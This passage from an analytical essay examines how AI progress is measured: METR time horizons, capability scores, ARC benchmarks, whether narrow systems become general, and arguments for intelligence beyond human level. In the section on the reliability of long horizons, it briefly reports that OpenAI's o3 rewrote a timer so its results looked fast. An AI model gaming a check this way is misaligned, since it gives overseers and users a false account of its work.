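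*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizon estimates for successive models. They rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time for the horizon of 3.6 months, down from METR's original estimate of seven.

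A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, which is about the same as Genewein and colleagues' estimate for effective compute. On this measure, ability has lately grown almost in proportion to compute, which is far from the 12 per cent that the text-prediction law would suggest. This pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer increase it so quickly.

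### Two charts of the same progress

The two measures are close to being the same measure with a different vertical axis. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that a simple formula converts one into the other fairly well:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

| Model | Released | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
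| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

The close match isn't an independent test, because METR's results for models like these went into the formula. But the table shows that whether progress slowed down or sped up depends on the unit. The step from o1 to GPT-5 is about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to o1 when measured by capability score, but about four times as large when measured in minutes.

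There is no good reason to treat either unit as the real one. The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve in its formula. Lewis notes that other S-shaped curves fit benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently. He compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 only because psychologists defined the scale that way. The index ranks models sensibly but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

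An hour is the same length everywhere, but the time people need for a task may increase exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take a layman weeks of study, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times as intelligent. The time also depends on who does the task, since METR found that its own engineers did some tasks about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the human times. Lewis finds that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 per cent of METR's tasks it completes, so steady gains in the number of correct answers appear on the chart as exponential growth.

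Treating capability as proportional to time horizon leads to strange conclusions. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. By that measure, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Ability could still be described as growing exponentially if it is measured by usefulness. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can do twice as much work unaided may be twice as useful, even if it is only slightly more intelligent. Lewis considers this argument and thinks money may be the least bad measure available.

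### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both measures began to rise faster in 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models. Lewis suggests that the two may not be independent evidence of an acceleration, because they may share a measurement error. Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The newer tests also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. An index that adds such tests can rise faster even if ability is growing at the same pace as before.

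METR's task suite similarly joins two kinds of task, single-step tasks and longer ones. Models improved faster once they had mastered the single-step tasks and moved on to the longer ones, which also seem to separate models more sharply. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such join, shows no acceleration. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and better training methods could still explain much of the rise. But the agreement between the two charts is weaker evidence than it seems.

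### How reliable are the long horizons?

The time horizon is least certain for the most capable models. In METR's January 2026 task suite, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR estimated most of those times rather than measuring them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's range for the model's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

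Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's horizon. Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks, and editing the data so that it passes them all reduces its horizon by about a quarter. The change makes the fitted curve steeper, so the curve drops below 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's model o3, asked to make a program run faster, had rewritten the timer so that every result looked fast. METR can count such a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. Because there are so few long tasks, the choice can change a leading model's horizon considerably.

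Critics also object to the 50 per cent standard. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), calls it a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95 or 99 per cent. METR does publish horizons for 80 per cent success, which have grown at a similar rate but are much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in early 2026, the 80 per cent horizon was about 4 hours and the 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours.

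Putting 16 and 4 hours into METR's formula gives a β of 1, which implies 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. This is an extrapolation, and the curve fits short tasks poorly, but it shows why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an employer can leave a system alone for two working days.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledged. A computer scores every task, no other people or AI agents take part, and few tasks involve scarce resources or severe penalties for mistakes. He also criticizes METR for basing its human times on a small, biased sample. Unless real work becomes harder for AI as the models improve, such flaws should mostly shift the curve up or down without changing its growth rate much. But they matter a great deal for predicting when AI will replace a programmer.

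### Counting in dollars

METR has tried a measure that doesn't require a unit of intelligence. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI gives better value below that budget, and the human does above it. The costs include wages, the price of running the AI and the compute for experiments.

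METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

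GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, which buys 22 hours of human work at the assumed wage of $150 an hour. The estimate of human costs is rough because it relies on interviews with two contributors and estimates from an AI model. The result still suggests that the best of these models were useful for small pieces of research but poor value for large ones.

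### Naam's comparison with real research

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), Ramez Naam compared the benchmark horizons with work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have reported how often their AI agents complete assignments of different lengths. From these reports, Naam calculated that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from capability scores were roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as Naam's figures.

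If real-world horizons doubled as quickly as METR's, this thirty-three-fold gap would only mean a delay of about 18 months, the time that roughly five doublings take at METR's latest pace. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Google has published data for only one period, so this claim relies on OpenAI's figures alone.

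OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length in March and October. The last two rows of the table show the horizons from fitting METR's curve to each month's two rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
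| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This rough calculation supports Naam's figure of about 16 minutes and his claim that the 80 per cent horizon has grown slowly. But the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's pace. OpenAI's agents apparently became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80 per cent figures are less certain than the 50 per cent figures because they come from extending the curve far below two hours.

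Even at 50 per cent success, the October horizon is only about an eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, whereas OpenAI uses the times of its own researchers, who know their projects and work faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of ten. That would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold, which messy instructions and unfamiliar software could plausibly explain, although these differences wouldn't explain a gap that keeps widening.

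OpenAI's growth figures also call for some caution, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. iXBT reports that OpenAI itself warns of this. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers began to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but in only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 69 per cent for communication tasks and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. An average horizon for "research" doesn't show these differences, and researchers still have to do whatever the agents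 can't. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI had earlier reported that agents were working at more stages of research than before, though rarely on high-level planning.

METR had long warned that success on its tidy tasks doesn't translate directly into success at work. On 20 November 2026, the day Naam's essay appeared, it published a new set of tests, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results where success depends on judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models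 to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

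## Why would narrow systems become general?

METR's November results show that systems can improve quickly at one kind of task and much less at another. Growth curves can't predict which tasks will benefit. They track improvement at what systems already do and don't measure the range of tasks systems can do, which is the subject of the generality premise.

Game-playing machines became superhuman without becoming general. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers had largely tuned by hand. Faster chips would have made it better at chess, but no increase in speed would have enabled it to play draughts.

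AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned much of its skill from about 30 million positions in human games and then from playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero used a single learning method to master Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from only the rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Although the method was fairly general, each network was narrow because its training rewarded only winning one game.

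### One task that contains many others

Developers train language models on an objective that sounds just as narrow, predicting the next word of a text, but people write about almost everything. To continue "The capital of Peru is", a model needs some geography, and to continue "17 + 25 =" it needs arithmetic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story that ends with the name of the murderer. A model can predict that name reliably only if it has followed the plot. Improving at any of these tasks lowers the same average error, so training rewards them all. A network of limited size also can't store a separate trick for every sentence, so training favours methods that work across many texts.

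Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. They argued that learning to translate, for example, is the same prediction problem restricted to certain passages, so a perfect predictor of all text would also translate perfectly. They trained a network with 1.5 billion parameters on about 8 million web pages, then tested it on tasks they hadn't trained it for. When they typed "TL;DR:" after an article, it produced a rough summary. It could translate a little French into English, although they had deliberately removed non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text. The same network could attempt all the tasks, but it did most of them badly and answered only 4 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly.

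GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern, without changing any of its parameters. Given examples of three-digit addition, GPT-3 got 80 per cent of new sums right, while a version less than a tenth the size got fewer than 10 per cent. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the sums and found only 17, so GPT-3 was not simply recalling the answers. But its method was still unreliable, since it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right.

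These results are the best early evidence that narrow systems can become general. OpenAI mainly increased the scale, and translation, arithmetic and question answering all improved together.

### From completing text to doing work

GPT-3 continued text but didn't reliably follow instructions. When asked a question, it might write more questions, as a web page often does. OpenAI dealt with this in 2022 by having people rank the model's answers and using reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. Raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models also followed some instructions in other languages and about computer code, both of which were rare in the extra training data.

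Developers later used reinforcement learning to improve models' abilities as well as their behaviour. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experiment in which it rewarded a language model mainly for correct final answers. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, the model's score rose from 16 to 71 per cent. The model also began to check and revise its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

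Tools further extended the range of tasks that models could do. A model writes a command, such as a web search or a short program, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from. This lets a general system use narrow ones for tasks it does badly. A language model that multiplies unreliably can use a calculator, and one that plays chess poorly can run Stockfish. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-6 Astra analysing scientific data, building a website to present it and testing whether the site works. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6 per cent.

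Developers reached this breadth by training one network on very varied material, not by joining specialist systems together. The specialists became the network's tools. This history doesn't much resemble Urban's staircase, in which each narrow system adds a step.

### The universal learner

There is also a theoretical case that broad prediction leads towards general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues begin with a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

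intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It treats every computable world as a hypothesis and initially considers the simpler ones more probable, a rule from Solomonoff's theory of prediction. It updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and always chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It explores whenever it expects the information to gain it more reward than it loses by exploring. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and with suitable algorithms, more computing power improves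 the approximation.

Language models are relevant because AIXI's predictor could, in principle, do most of what AIXI does. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression. A program that predicts which words are likely can encode them in fewer bits, and the best way to compress varied data is to find the rules that produced it. Training a huge network to predict varied text can therefore be seen as a limited version of what AIXI does. Adding planning and decision-making should produce a general agent.

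Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They don't know how closely reinforcement learning and today's agent software approximate the missing planning, and they note that current models still struggle with very long tasks and with learning continuously. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapid growth in compute for linear gains in intelligence. The theory gives a reason to think no fundamental barrier separates prediction from general intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a feasible amount of compute is enough.

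### Do abilities rise together?

If language models are becoming generally more capable, a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on others. In 2025, Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability score and found that this was largely true. The score explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40.

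The exceptions suggest some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images and geography. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

But correlated scores don't prove that one ability produces another. A school with a large budget may have both better laboratories and a better football team, even though chemistry lessons don't improve football. Similarly, a rich AI company can train its model on mathematics, law and programming separately, and the model's scores will rise in all three. To find out whether the abilities are connected, researchers have to train a model on one subject and test it on another.

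### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict from the small models what the next large one can do.

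Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Steady improvement on single digits then looks like a sudden jump on whole answers:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
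|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the apparent jumps in ability mostly became smooth curves. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps in performance, but perhaps not all of them. In 2024 Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. On such tasks, gradual improvement can make a system useful quite suddenly.

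Both sides of the dispute agree that larger models acquired abilities nobody had specifically trained them to have, so the dispute matters more for forecasting than for whether narrow systems can become general.

### Does training on checkable tasks spread?

Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and programming. This training supports the generality premise if it makes models better at reasoning in general. If it only makes them better at mathematics and programming, developers will have to repeat the work for every other field.

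The evidence is mixed on whether training a model in one subject improves it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The researchers then trained the same starting model on mathematics in two ways and found that the method affected whether the gains carried over. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at those subjects.

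Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers from six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Models trained with reinforcement learning got better at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from other fields. They got better at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on problems from the same field. This is probably because pre-training had already covered mathematics, programming and science well, so reinforcement learning on almost anything helped the models use what they had learned.

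In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of general intelligence, draws a similar conclusion about the leading systems. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they already have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so the foundation expects companies to automate the most profitable fields first. On this view, AI becomes general one field at a time, as companies pay to automate each one.

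Human reasoning also works much better on familiar material, although the foundation calls this dependence on knowledge strange because it thinks people do not share it. In a classic psychology experiment, most people fail to work out which cards they must turn over to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers. Most people solve the logically identical problem when the rule is about who may drink alcohol in a bar. People do usually need far less material than AI systems before it becomes familiar.

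### The ARC tests

In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, created ARC-AGI-1, a test designed to separate reasoning from prior knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years, larger language models made little progress on the test, and the best entry in a 2020 competition got about 20 per cent. Scores rose quickly once OpenAI introduced reasoning models in late 2024.

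ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same format but needs more steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle on average, up from 30 seconds. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, noted that language models scored above 90 per cent in many categories of a broad knowledge test but below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems were separate challenges. The gap has since closed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in that year's competition and that the winner scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the previous winner.

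The high scores are harder to interpret. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours using the code found in ARC puzzles, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the code. This suggests its training included a good deal of ARC material. The final puzzles were secret, but a model that has practised on millions of similar ones may need little new reasoning to solve them.

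Human scores also depend on who takes the test. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original secret puzzles, but nobody has said how they were chosen. In an independent study, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 per cent on the harder of the two public sets.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible controls, and has to work out the rest, including how to win. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them could finish it. The claim that "Humans can solve 100 per cent" therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

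The scoring rewards quick learning. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a small cap on the bonus for beating the human figure. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes five times as many scores 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. The leading models scored 0.5 per cent or less at release, which is too low for inefficient play alone to explain. They failed to complete most of the levels.

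| Model | When tested | What the software preserved between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Only what the model wrote down | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September 2026 | Only what the model wrote down | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Only what the model wrote down | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Its full reasoning, shortened when necessary | 99.9% |

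Many news reports compared the last score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison because the test conditions differed. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the setting for no extra reasoning, well above its best score without preserved reasoning. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July with the same two changes, as it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

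Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites critics who attribute the result to heavy optimisation of the prompts rather than general intelligence. But preserving a model's reasoning between moves isn't a strategy specific to these games. People remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the 99.9 per cent run is arguably the fairer comparison with a person, and the 62.7 per cent run with other models. The foundation had seen a game-specific strategy when software that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

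ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning preserved and at the highest effort, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes on the objects, the rules and its plans in a compact algebraic shorthand. Before the launch, the foundation had wrongly expected that AI would need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

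The foundation still doesn't call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. OpenAI also had six months to study the format before Astra appeared, and outsiders can't tell how much its training included similar games. Even so, Astra's result is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that a language model can handle tasks its developers did not foresee, because the secret games were designed to differ from the public ones.

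### The first-step fallacy

Some critics think advances in narrow AI are the wrong measure of progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a "first-step fallacy" in AI, the assumption that any success, however limited, is a step along a continuous path to human intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

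The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the first being that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and GPT-3 as first steps towards something larger, but in her view AI kept running into the same obstacle, common sense, which includes the enormous amount people know about objects, causes and other people but rarely put into words. Nobody knew how to give a machine this knowledge.

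She and Dreyfus were right about Deep Blue, which led to better chess programs and not to general AI. Muehlhauser's objection to Urban rests on the same kind of history. GPT-3, by contrast, led to successors that extend the same basic method and can do a far wider range of tasks. They also learned a good deal of common sense from text. Even GPT-3 correctly answered nearly nine in ten questions on a standard test of common sense, such as what is too big when "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".

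This only partly answers the objection. Steady progress with the present kind of system could still stop short of general intelligence if the missing abilities need a different kind. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI, but they expect researchers to find at least some of the missing parts by developing those methods further.

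AI models still have patchy common sense about physical objects. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine leading models wrote code to control a simulated robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse without disturbing any packages, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano. None got any laundry into the washing machine. In a separate trial, seven broke a dish at least once despite being told it was fragile.

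Some of this may come from the connection between the model and the robot. In another experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten, with no change to the model. Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI also excludes physical tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to do chores such as laundry.

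An average score is a poor test of generality because a system that is superhuman in some fields and useless in others can have the same average as a competent person. To match capable people across most cognitive tasks, such a system has to improve where it is weakest. If developers add training for each weakness they notice, its scores will become more even, but it may be no better at tasks they overlooked.

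### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet made a related distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the first ARC test. Skill is how well a system does a task. Intelligence, for him, is how efficiently it acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. With unlimited training data, a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill without making the system more intelligent. AlphaZero's chess is an example, because it needed tens of millions of practice games. A chart of rising skill could therefore show that training budgets have grown while intelligence, in this sense, has stayed the same.

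By this measure, language models start at a large disadvantage. BabyLM, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters, has organisers who estimate that number at no more than about 100 million by the age of 13. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many.

Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 weakens Chollet's objection but doesn't remove it. The test counts actions from the first move of each game and leaves out everything the model learned in training. Human players also arrive with years of experience and brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so it isn't obvious where the count should start. Chollet's formula is meant to include this earlier knowledge, but nobody knows how to measure it in either models or humans.

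The argument about growth depends more on how efficiently the finished system learns than on how much its training cost. Expensive training need only happen once if the trained model can then learn any new job quickly, and a company can copy that model as often as it likes. The objection remains serious if new jobs require more of the expensive training.

### Learning that doesn't last

AI models normally lack continual learning because developers fix their parameters when training ends. A model can use the text in its context, but it doesn't permanently learn from its work. If a developer keeps training it on new material, it may lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

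The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that this makes models much less useful than their test scores suggest. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a mistake and writing instructions for the next. No student will play well, however good the instructions become, because much of the skill can't be written down. A human employee, by contrast, may be worth hiring mainly because of what they learn in their first six months.

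Developers have found partial substitutes. In one ARC-AGI-3 trial that allowed custom software, Astra wrote its own tools for a maze game, first a route planner and later programs for handling combat and moving guards. It could reuse them as the game went on, so it kept what it had learned in files instead of in its parameters. The models in the robot test also had five practice runs per task, during which they could save instructions for themselves.

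These methods work well for skills that a model can express in notes or code. They work less well for skills like playing the saxophone, Patel's example, and perhaps for the kind of judgement that METR found lacking. Astra's score jumped when the software preserved its reasoning, which shows how much better memory can help over the course of a game, but a job can take years to learn.

### Many services instead of one general agent

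K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs to build a single general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each designed for a limited task. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might check their work or send requests to the right service. Together they could do everything people want done, though none of them would be an AGI.

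The obvious difficulty is a task for which no service exists. The same problem stops Aguirre's ten thousand narrow systems from adding up to an AGI. Drexler answers that one of the services would develop new ones. If AI automates AI research, it can define an unfamiliar task, gather data and train a specialist to do it. The collection is then general because it can keep extending itself. Drexler compared this to human societies, which can do far more than any of their members partly because people specialise.

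He also expected specialised systems to be cheaper and more reliable, and there is still some evidence for this. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* compares leading general models with one trained specifically on car repair. The specialist model identified the exact version of 19 in 20 cars, while the best general model identified 4 in 20. It also found the right part first 75 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent. However, the company that sells the specialist model ran the test. The model also had access to licensed manufacturers' data, and the general models might have done better with the same information.

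However, the market has mostly moved the other way. The main AI companies sell general models that can translate, write code and search for information, and the same model often does the planning too. Companies do run teams of AI agents with different roles, which resembles Drexler's picture. But Genewein and colleagues note that the specialisation is often superficial, because the agents are usually copies of one general model with different instructions. Much of the gain from using a team comes from the agents working in parallel.

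Broad pre-training helps explain why Drexler's version hasn't become the norm so far. A model that specializes in contract law still needs to understand ordinary language, arithmetic and how businesses work, and teaching these once to a shared model costs less than training every specialist from scratch. Specialists may become more common if the cost of running large general models starts to matter more than the cost of training.

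Drexler's proposal makes the generality premise easier to satisfy, since no single system has to do everything. Most of the difficulty then lies in the service that builds the other services. It has to train good specialists for fields where data is scarce and no program can check the answers, and present methods transfer least well to those fields.

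## Why would progress continue far beyond human level?

A machine that can learn any job people do is not yet a superintelligence. The argument also requires that human ability is not a special point in AI progress and that much greater ability is possible.

Biology gives good reason to think that intelligence can go far beyond human level. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and grow from a single cell. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while signals between computer chips travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not skill at physics. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence that can start a technological civilisation, because they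 began building one soon after they became clever enough.

Physics also leaves room for progress far beyond human level. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature 20 watts is enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and each erases 1,000 bits, it still uses several thousand times the minimum energy. This limit applies to computation rather than directly to intelligence, but nobody has found a reason for intelligence to reach its limit first. In chess, the ratings of programs passed the world champion's and kept rising.

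### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, in the way people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

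Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. The table's last column matches them to Bostrom's forms.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | Faster thinking, or many lines of thought at once | Speed |
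| Memory | Memorising large parts of the internet | Quality |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer | Speed |
| Exact copying | Starting thousands of trained workers at once | Collective |
| Shared experience | Improving every copy with what one has learned | Collective |

Brains may also have some advantages over digital computers. Brain-like analogue hardware could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. Exchanging information very slowly may also force people to form compact, useful abstractions that a machine with a fast connection never needs.

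Copying an AI exactly could produce a superintelligence without making any single system more capable. Suppose an AI is as capable as a good researcher, and a company runs 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. A person works about 1,800 hours a year, while a copy can work all 8,760. Each copy then does the work of about 49 people, and together they do the work of roughly 490,000. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at beating tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. Twenty thousand experts would do 200,000 years of work in that time, which the copies would match in about five months.

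The copies would also be easier to organise than people. Large companies pass information through layers of managers because nobody can talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive could talk to nearly everyone.

But this arithmetic counts hours of work, and more hours help only if the problem can be divided up. Copies also share blind spots. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with only 60 per cent for 101 equally accurate copies that all make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together.

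### From AI to AI+ to AI++

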